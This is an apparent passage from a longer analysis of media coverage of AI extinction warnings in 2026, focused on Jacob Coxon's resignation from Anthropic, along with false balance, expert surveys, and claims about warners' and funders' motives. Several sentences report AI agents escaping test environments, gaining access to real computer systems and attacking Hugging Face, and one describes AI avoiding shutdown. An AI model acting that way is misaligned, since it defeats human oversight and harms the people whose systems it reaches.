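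Conflict also produced sweeping statements about SB 1047. Some opponents claimed that it could send developers to prison, which Wiener denied, and others claimed that it would drive the AI industry out of California. A reader who followed the dispute could have learned the bill's main provisions and still been unsure what they would do. American state legislatures consider hundreds of far less contentious AI bills each year, and these seldom get national coverage. SB 1047 got more attention than most proposals, but it did so because of the same news values that favour warnings.

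### Whether warnings take room from proposals

The research on headlines, sound bites and press releases does not address the third premise. Wetts's figures show that some messages succeed more often than others, but not that any release failed because another took its place.

Two of Galtung and Ruge's factors have opposite implications for a policy proposal that follows a frightening AI story. They expected editors to want a varied mix of news, so each additional story of one kind has to be more important than the last to get in. An editor who already has a frightening AI story for tonight's programme might therefore reject an item on AI licensing. But they also expected a subject that had made headlines to remain news for some time, even after the original event had faded. On that view, the frightening story would make it easier for the next AI item to get in, including a dull one. Harcup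 and O'Neill found that 31% of the lead stories in their 2014 sample followed up subjects already in the news.

Sweeping statements are most likely to displace coverage of policy proposals where space is fixed, such as on a front page or in a half-hour newscast. A news website has almost unlimited space, but its reporters have limited time, and a reporter who spends an afternoon collecting reactions to a warning has less time to read a bill.

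Bail and Wetts's methods could be used to test whether famous warnings displace policy proposals or help them get coverage. A researcher would collect AI policy proposals on the day of publication, including those that nobody reported, and count the articles that explained who should do what and under which conditions. If warnings displace proposals, those published in the same week as a famous warning should get fewer such articles than similar proposals from a quiet week. If warnings help proposals get coverage, those published in the following month should get more.

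## The Coxon resignation of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one frightening sentence spread around the world, while several outlets left out the one measure he suggested. The case only partly supports the argument that news media favor sweeping statements over policy proposals, because Coxon had suggested very little policy, he qualified his warning on air, and better-known people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences.

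Coxon was 27, British and a mathematician by training. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had almost no online presence, and a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

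### From an exclusive to the evening news

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, offering it the story ahead of its rivals, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted. The Journal published at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, and Coxon posted his thread on X at 8:04, according to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuse on X that is hostile to him. The Journal therefore chose the story when Coxon's account had hardly any followers, and can't have been responding to a viral post. Most other newsrooms chose it later, when they could see how many people had viewed the thread.

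At 9:27 p.m., Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Within about a day of resigning, Coxon had appeared on NBC, on CNN with Anderson Cooper and on Fox News with Bret Baier, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. He also spoke to Axios on Wednesday. PBS News Hour covered the story that evening in *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), but its guest was Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter from the Journal, rather than Coxon. NPR and CBS News interviewed Coxon on Thursday, and ABC's *This Week* on Sunday. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, which gave him more authority on the subject than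 his work on pretraining did.

ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with AI on Monday 14 September, but by then there was more recent AI news than the resignation. On 12 September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027. On the 14th Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. A public dispute between the president and the heads of two of the world's most valuable companies would probably have led the news without Coxon. He may still have contributed indirectly, if his thread encouraged the two executives to speak.

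The wording on television was dramatic. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column attacking the other networks, records that Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" The following evening, David Muir of ABC attributed the estimate of more than 10% to a former AI researcher. The estimate came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Muir's version merged two speakers into one person who had both resigned and given the estimate.

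Nobody appears to have published a count of the articles or broadcast minutes about the resignation. A Fox News media column, which survives in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, attributes a sense of looming crisis to the volume of coverage but gives no figure. Writers usually cite views on X to show the size of the story, but those do not measure news coverage.

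### The sentence that spread

The thread had seven posts. In the most famous, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* called this the line that spread. A phrase from the opening post, "gambling with our lives", also spread, appearing in the headlines *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

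Coxon's sentence is about what AI developers believe, which he was well placed to know after three years among them. Other insiders could confirm or deny it, and Hubinger and Samuel Marks both confirmed it. Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, accepts in his newsletter Interconnects that a substantial group at the leading laboratories shares Coxon's views, though he is not sure it is a majority.

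Some journalists turned this report about beliefs into a forecast. NDTV's headline, *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, kept the danger and the date but left out the people who believed in them. In the Associated Press wire story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) instead weakened the original claim in two respects, writing that *some* people working on AI believed it could *threaten* human life.

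The rest of the thread was about competition. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He thought that private companies should not take such a gamble on their own. He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, but, as Stanciuc pointed out, he did not accuse either company of faking it.

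Coxon also discussed remedies. He called events such as the attack on Hugging Face "warning shots" that made informal agreements on pace between American laboratories more thinkable, and said that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". NDTV, International Business Times and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* all reported the possible ban, and Mint also mentioned his call for coordination between companies. Huamani and Nolan mentioned neither the ban nor the call for coordination. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also left out both and concentrated on the shares he had given up by leaving. Six articles are too few to generalize from, but the omission from the Associated Press story probably mattered most, because other outlets republish its reports, as PBS did with this one.

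Coxon offered very little policy for outlets to leave out, however. He gave half a sentence to the possibility of a temporary ban and did not say who would impose it, which models it would cover or how long it would last, so even quoting him in full would not have told readers how one might work. He was hardly more specific on 5 October, when he told New York City Council that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), and asked companies to give scientists time to improve their control of AI. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the thread was another doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That criticism applies to Coxon at least as much as to the journalists who quoted him.

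Interviewers could have asked Coxon more about what should be done. In WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), a transcript of the NPR interview, Scott Detrow's first four questions were about what Coxon had seen, what the threat might look like, what was already happening and why the companies carried on. These are sensible questions for listeners new to the argument, but none was about what anybody should do. Coxon did tell Baier that international cooperation was the only way out.

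### What he said about today's models

Coxon had room on television to make his most important qualification. On NBC he said that current models posed no significant risk. He told Cooper on CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", and said the worst today's systems could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He was worried about a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. On NBC he guessed that models would start to become very dangerous in about a year, though it might take six months or two to three years. Hubinger added a similar qualification in a second post on X.

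This qualification was less visible in the headlines. CBS News used the headline *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, although the article's first sentence states that AI is safe for people to use today. People who saw only the headline would have missed this part of Coxon's view, which both the article and the interview included.

Axios and the Korea Times called Coxon a whistleblower in their headlines, a label he rejects. The word suggests he had exposed hidden wrongdoing, but he maintains that he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards gave his departure its own entry, *Anthropic Researcher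 Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although no AI system had malfunctioned, so it evidently treated a warning as an event, as the news outlets had.

### Longer texts from the same weeks

Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post on the same danger. He argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI, but that racing towards systems that build their own successors was risky. He wanted laboratories to slow down voluntarily and also favoured binding rules that might force them all to. Pachocki was much more senior than Coxon and said more about policy.

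Nolan gave Pachocki's post two paragraphs near the end of her article on Coxon. *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026), from the Hungarian site Infostart, does much the same, presenting him after Coxon and Hubinger as a third worried expert who urges extreme caution. The resignation may have pushed a more useful text into the background, or it may have given general reporters a reason to mention a technical blog post they would otherwise have ignored. A researcher would need to know how many outlets covered Pachocki before Tuesday evening to tell which.

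Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by contrast, published an essay of about 3,800 words after the resignation. Its length evidently did not keep him out of the news, and the Fox News media column lists it among the things that drove the coverage. The essay got him onto CNN, where Cooper asked him whether he honestly believed that AI could kill all humans, a question the author of a short text had also faced. Amodei answered that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that there was some chance of things going wrong but not such a high one.

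### Earlier warnings that reached fewer people

Comparing Coxon's thread with earlier warnings from people at AI companies weakens the case that news media especially favor alarming claims. Most of the figures come from Lichtenberg.

| | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Open letter, July 2026 | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Senior safety researcher at OpenAI | Senior safety researcher at Anthropic | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic |
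| Main message | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | The US government should support tools for pacing AI development | AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | No published figure | More than 100 million overnight |
| After OpenAI's agents escaped? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US opinion on data centres | Not yet a major issue | Turning against them | Majority opposed | Majority opposed |

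At 100 million views, Coxon's post had about 16 times as many as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, and it later passed 170 million. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but views are not a count of people, since one person who sees a post three times can account for three views.

Lichtenberg overstates the similarity in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike's best-known complaint was about one company's priorities and gave no date for a catastrophe. Sharma's warning was broader and harder to summarise. He resigned in a two-page letter with footnotes, worried about several connected crises besides AI, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. His resignation also competed for coverage with other news that week, when two co-founders left Elon Musk's xAI and an OpenAI researcher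 explained in the *New York Times* that she had resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT.

Sharma had a small audience on X, but he still made the news. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* put his most sweeping phrase in its headline while describing the warning as cryptic. Newsrooms had been reporting alarming statements about AI since at least 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction received international coverage. The clearest change in September 2026 was how far one such statement spread on social media and how long the story stayed in the news.

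The July letter is the most useful comparison for testing whether journalists prefer sweeping statements to policy. It asked a government to act, and it came after OpenAI's agents escaped. Its signatories, who numbered more than 1,300 according to Nolan, included Pachocki and co-founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that the political response to it was nothing like the response to Coxon. But the letter also had no central figure like Coxon, who gave up his shares two months before he would have owned them. One pair of cases can't show whether the letter did worse because it was about policy or because it lacked such a story.

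### Explanations for the reach

Coxon attributes it to timing. He told Wired, as Gizmodo reported, that AI models' recent escapes from test environments had prepared the public. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of such environments and gained access to real computer systems. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says these incidents and new AI results in mathematics had since dried the ground out.

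This explanation accounts well for the difference between Coxon's case and those of Leike and Sharma, who resigned before the incidents. The incidents also made Coxon a better guest. When Detrow asked what was already happening that worried him, he could describe a real attack, while Hinton in 2023 had to rely mostly on hypothetical ones. The July letter is harder to explain, since it appeared after the first escape. More incidents had come to light by September, but nobody has shown that these made the difference.

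Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres. Polls showed that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. Shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. In a July poll by Fox News, 70% opposed data centres in their own communities, according to Salon's *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (2026). People who already resent AI companies may be more willing to pass on an insider's accusation against them.

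However, these polls covered construction and electricity, not extinction, and there is no evidence connecting the people who oppose data centres with those who shared the thread. The July letter appeared when opinion was already hostile. American electricity bills also can't explain why news sites in Hungary, India and Argentina covered the story, although these sites may have followed the American press.

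In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport found the endorsements more shocking than the resignation because former employees had made such claims before, but now the company's own head of alignment science agreed. The endorsements also helped reporters, who had an unknown source making a remarkable claim about his colleagues and could now quote a named colleague in support. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) focused on three Anthropic researchers instead of Coxon alone.

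Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread appeared, when it was already spreading, so his support can't have started its spread, but it probably helped turn a popular post into a news story. Senior support was not enough by itself, since the July letter had plenty of it. Lichtenberg also counts Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but Benton had left the company in late August, according to the Hindustan Times profile.

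Planned publicity played a part. Coxon told CNN he had drafted the thread with a friend and asked other friends to repost it. Parker Thayer, an investigative journalist who believes the resignation launched a professional campaign, found that the first three accounts to quote the thread did so within 15 minutes. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), a conservative article that repeats his findings, identifies the account holders as staff of groups that campaign on AI policy. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day.

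A later report by the technology publication Pirate Wires described an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. On the same day, Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats the email as proof that his answer was false. The email doesn't contradict what Coxon told the *Washington Post*, that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted, but his answer to Baier was broader. As Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out, the Pirate Wires report does not challenge what he said about AI.

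Publicity explains how an unknown researcher got an exclusive and a quick start, but it doesn't explain the eventual size of the audience well. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no staged campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. This is a good argument that money alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that the planning was unimportant, since even a receptive public needs something to react to. Lambert's description, "opportunistic media coordination", seems about right. He suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups for help shortly before posting, and thinks that nobody involved expected the result.

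The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process, the availability cascade, that could turn such a start into a sensation. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Editors can take part too if they treat a rival's coverage as a sign that a warning matters, much as producers book guests who have already appeared elsewhere.

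Some of the coverage of Coxon fits this pattern. Axios, Mint and Fortune all reported the post's view count. PBS interviewed a journalist from the newspaper that broke the story. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, and Wikipedia's rules require that the subject of such an article has received significant coverage in reliable sources.

However, cascades are hard to test after the event. The idea explains how a small early lead can grow very large, but not why this post had the lead. Researchers find that the trigger, such as which accounts happen to share something first, is often close to arbitrary, so part of the gap between Coxon and Sharma may be luck. Lichtenberg also stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Neither the 100 million views nor the possible cascade behind them affects how credible Coxon's claim is compared with Hinton's.

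## Balance between warners and sceptics, and the question of motives

Critics of the September 2026 coverage agreed that journalists had struck the wrong balance but disagreed about who had received too much attention. Some thought that warnings of extinction got far too much airtime, others that newsrooms had neglected the danger for years, and others that the whole debate left out the people AI already harms. Many also accused the speakers, and sometimes the reporters, of having something to gain. Both kinds of complaint are hard to settle, because expert opinion on extinction is too divided to establish what the correct balance would be, and a speaker's motive affects only some of what they say.

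### When balance is false

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. A reporter can therefore be guilty of it only if somebody knows which view is better supported.

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closer to what climate scientists thought.

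In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared how often 386 prominent contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists. In mainstream outlets alone the difference was only about 1%, but even equal visibility was more than the contrarians' far weaker research records warranted.

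Both teams could call the coverage distorted because they could compare it with decades of measurements and a large scientific literature that mostly agreed.

### What AI researchers think about extinction

Nothing comparable exists for AI extinction risk, which concerns an event that has never happened. The best substitute is a survey of researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

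These numbers have several weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The question combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. Building AI systems doesn't train anyone to forecast their effects on the world. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

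Severin Field's smaller and newer survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests one source of the disagreement. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas. They may be less worried because they haven't met the arguments, or people who find the arguments convincing may be more likely to study them. Both surveys came before AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

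Forecasters disagree even more. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. It also cites a study in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Part of the gap arises because the two groups considered different outcomes and dates. But AI specialists in the tournament that produced the 0.38% figure gave a median of 3% on the same question, about eight times as high.

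Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher quoted by the newspaper, has written that the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but that such a wide spread mainly shows how little anyone knows. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly criticises AI researchers for comparing personal probabilities without any method for calculating them. This is an equally good reason to distrust precise figures and claims that the risk is zero.

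A reporter who pairs a warner with a sceptic on whether AI might ever cause extinction is thus not repeating the false balance of climate coverage. But the pairing can still mislead if one guest thinks extinction is almost certain and the other thinks the idea is absurd, because viewers hear nothing from the many researchers whose estimates fall in between. Narrower claims are easier to weigh. Reporters don't need a second opinion on whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they should not present it as an open question whether today's chatbots are about to kill everyone, since even Coxon says they are not.

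### Too much attention or too little

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, makes the most careful case that extinction gets too much airtime. He accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but argues that Coxon has no special knowledge of how a machine would exterminate a species, and that the media rarely distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge. Marcus argues that even a superintelligent system with hostile aims would have to overcome human resistance everywhere. He says he has never seen a warner address that step convincingly, and he found the relevant part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak.

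Interviewers could have pressed their guests on this point. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only express shock when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable". The article also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks journalists treat any industry insider, optimist or pessimist, as an expert and put outside critics in a "sceptics box".

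Bode is harsher, arguing that Coxon offered no evidence and that a story about killer software suits news organisations because it brings clicks without challenging anybody rich. His point about evidence is a fair criticism of the thread, which contained little argument. But he also describes Coxon's main fear as software that has already become sentient and escaped, whereas Coxon was worried about a future system and said so in interviews.

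People who think the danger was under-reported can point to the same insiders. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reported that Coxon wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, journalists who quoted those people accurately for years still gave the public too mild an impression of what they believed. The content analyses also lend some support to the view that the danger was under-reported, since existential risk appeared in under 3% of the AI articles in the 27-country collection. A danger that the median researcher thinks has a 5% or greater chance of happening could reasonably receive more attention than that, because the harm would be so large.

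The idea also took a long time to reach general news. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls interviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's circle a decade earlier, when only a small group on the edge of the technology world shared their fears. He didn't believe them then. The delay in coverage doesn't show that editors were wrong to wait, since the capable systems that Bostrom's circle feared did not exist in 2016.

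A third group of critics rejects the contest between warners and sceptics. Lennard argues that extinction talk gives companies a convenient way to avoid known harms, whatever their executives sincerely believe. She notes that the warnings of September 2026 came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and the use of AI in classrooms. Her argument does not depend on anyone lying, so proof of sincerity does not answer it, but evidence that outlets covered both extinction and known harms would. Over the longer run, they did cover both. In the 27-country study, jobs, deception and other societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risk. However, that study ended in 2024, and a half-hour newscast that leads with extinction has less time for a lawsuit over a chatbot. Whether extinction news also makes audiences care less about present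 harms is a separate question.

Some editors try to avoid choosing between warners and sceptics. Brett Neely of NPR told Rose (2026), in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, that in the week after the resignation he edited a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity. It was meant to separate hyperbole from real grounds for concern. He also wants his team to report specific harms people are suffering now. Neither kind of coverage requires pairing a warner with a sceptic.

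### Warnings as marketing

The most common charge about motive is that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a warning can also promote the technology's power. Timing adds to the suspicion. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

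Coxon is a poor example of the charge. He left Anthropic before he owned any of his shares in it, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation of the company. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, as The Free Press Journal reported from his interview with Axios. He could profit from his own thread if warnings raise the value of AI companies, or lose money if they lead to a slowdown or strict rules, so his shareholding is not evidence of which outcome he wanted.

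The charge fits executives better, since they would benefit directly from investors' belief in the technology. But it assumes that warnings attract money, and the evidence for this is thin. Marcus claims that venture capitalists invest billions more every time somebody predicts the end of humanity, but he doesn't show that the predictions were the reason. AI companies also released better products and found more customers in those years. Lennard, a critic of the industry, notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, which would be odd if he were using the warnings to attract investors.

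Warnings could help companies without anyone intending it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written six months before the resignation, Marcus argued that mostly well-meaning campaigners had given AI laboratories free publicity and persuaded the White House that the laboratories' models were vital to the nation. On this account, a sincere warning could still be good for business, so reporters cannot judge a warning's sincerity by whether it benefited a company.

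In an older form of the charge, critics ask why anyone who feared extinction would build the technology. Marcus put that question to the signatories of the one-sentence statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He had signed the pause letter but not the statement. Coxon later said the answer he heard at Anthropic was that less responsible people would otherwise build it first. That reasoning may be self-serving, but it explains how someone could fear extinction and still work at an AI company.

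### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

Bode also suspects that doomsday talk prepares the way for protectionist laws. The fear is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large AI companies might, for example, welcome an expensive licence that start-ups can't afford. Conservatives share the suspicion, and Townhall warned of a monopoly built by the government.

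The record of the largest companies is mixed. A couple of weeks before Coxon resigned, Altman, Musk, Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government promoted a hands-off approach to AI. TechCentral.ie quotes Reuters' assessment that the big companies want either less regulation or a chance to shape it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's $100 million threshold would have spared most small competitors, so their opposition is consistent with wanting strict rules that burden only their rivals, but hard to reconcile with welcoming strict rules of any kind.

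Critics sometimes make the charge of capture without looking at the proposal. Science and Culture Today claimed that Bill Gates's ideas for limiting AI would hand Silicon Valley the powers of government, but in the passage it quoted, Gates argues that officials, teachers, health workers and community leaders should decide, not AI companies. A reporter can check a proposal for capture by asking who would write the rules, who would pay to comply and who would be exempt. The answers are in the proposal's text, so this charge, unlike the one about marketing, gives journalists a reason to report more policy detail.

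### The Tarbell Center and other funders

Reporters have also come under suspicion. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains journalists for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). Host newsrooms have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge. Much of the center's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has also recorded a $150,000 grant for reporting on current and future harms from AI.

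The connection led to a complaint in the autumn of 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the reporter, who was a Tarbell fellow, rather than about the reporting. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

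Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He added that OpenAI was attacking the journalist instead of answering the findings. People at several host newsrooms confirmed to Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Some fellows have written favourably about AI or critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

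A firewall of this kind doesn't answer the best objection, which is about selection. Downes observes that Tarbell has already exercised its influence once it has chosen its fellows. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic against Tarbell, makes the same point about Tarbell's grants for single articles: when the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff decide which pitches get the money. Tarbell told the Washington Examiner that it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But people can disagree about what it means to understand AI, and a selector who takes extinction risk seriously may see an applicant who thinks it is nonsense as less knowledgeable.

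Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, states in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that advanced AI might soon transform society and could pose society-wide risks, and that it covers AI "through that lens". Its funders have no say in which stories it runs.

Tarbell is quickly increasing its funding for AI journalism. It has promised $10 million by the end of 2027, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. NPR will receive the first two grants, $480,000 for a video podcast and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Tarbell's earlier grants were worth $20,000 at most.

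A few similar articles cannot show whether the money tilts coverage. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, published in the partisan newsletter amuse, cites as its main evidence that four Tarbell fellows at four outlets wrote about a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive on the same day in November 2026. But the newsletter also reports that the *New York Times* had broken the story 12 days earlier without any Tarbell fellows. Reporters on the AI beat were unlikely to ignore it. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk, to see whether they choose different speakers or risks, would provide better evidence, but nobody appears to have done this.

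Other funders should face the same questions. OpenAI and Microsoft together gave $10 million to a programme of AI fellowships at news organisations, half of it in software and credits, according to Radio Free's *ProPublica joins Lenfest Institute AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* (2025). OpenAI gave a further $10 million for local news, again half in credits, according to Columbia Journalism Review. These programmes pay newsrooms to use AI rather than to report on it, so they influence coverage less directly, but an editor whose budget depends on OpenAI still has a reason to criticise it less.

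In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Pulitzer Center accuses technology companies of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives" and offers nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate the effects of AI today. That is as much a choice of subject as Tarbell's. Without such money, though, newsrooms might publish less. Tarbell argues in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page, that most outlets can't afford long investigations of AI companies. This claim is self-interested but probably true.

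### What a motive can show

Industry speakers who dismiss the danger have at least as much to gain as those who warn of it. Asianet Newsable reports that Huang and Zuckerberg argued against broad slowdowns.

| Speaker | Position | Stake | What the stake could reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Warns of extinction | OpenAI shares | A higher value for OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Warn, and want slower development | They run AI companies that plan to sell shares | Belief in AI's power, or rules that suit large developers |
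| Jensen Huang | Opposes broad slowdowns | He runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips | Continued spending on AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Opposes broad slowdowns | He runs Meta, which builds AI | Freedom to develop and release models |

Huang's interest is the easiest to see, because a slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. A reporter who mentions Anthropic's share sale when reporting Amodei's warning should therefore mention Nvidia's sales when reporting Huang's reassurance.

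How much a speaker's motives matter depends on the claim. Coxon's statement that AI developers fear extinction is testimony that listeners can't check for themselves, so they have to ask whether he was in a position to know and whether he had a reason to lie. Confirmation from Hubinger and Marks supports his statement, but both work for Anthropic. Similar concern from the chief scientist of OpenAI, a rival company, supports it more strongly.

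Anyone can examine the steps of an argument, whatever the speaker's motives. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies to the psychologist's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing without limit. Alexander answers that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones in the everyday sense, and that at some point they will pass humans. Who paid either man would not change the strength of his argument. Alexander is also angry about what he sees as personal attacks in Pinker's writing, but he answers the arguments first and addresses the attacks separately.

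When Hubinger says that the chance of extinction is above 10%, he gives no calculation, so the audience has to trust his judgement, which his job may have distorted in either direction. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is plausible for forecasts, where enthusiasm and like-minded colleagues can mislead people, but not for facts about the companies themselves.

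### Disclosure that would help readers

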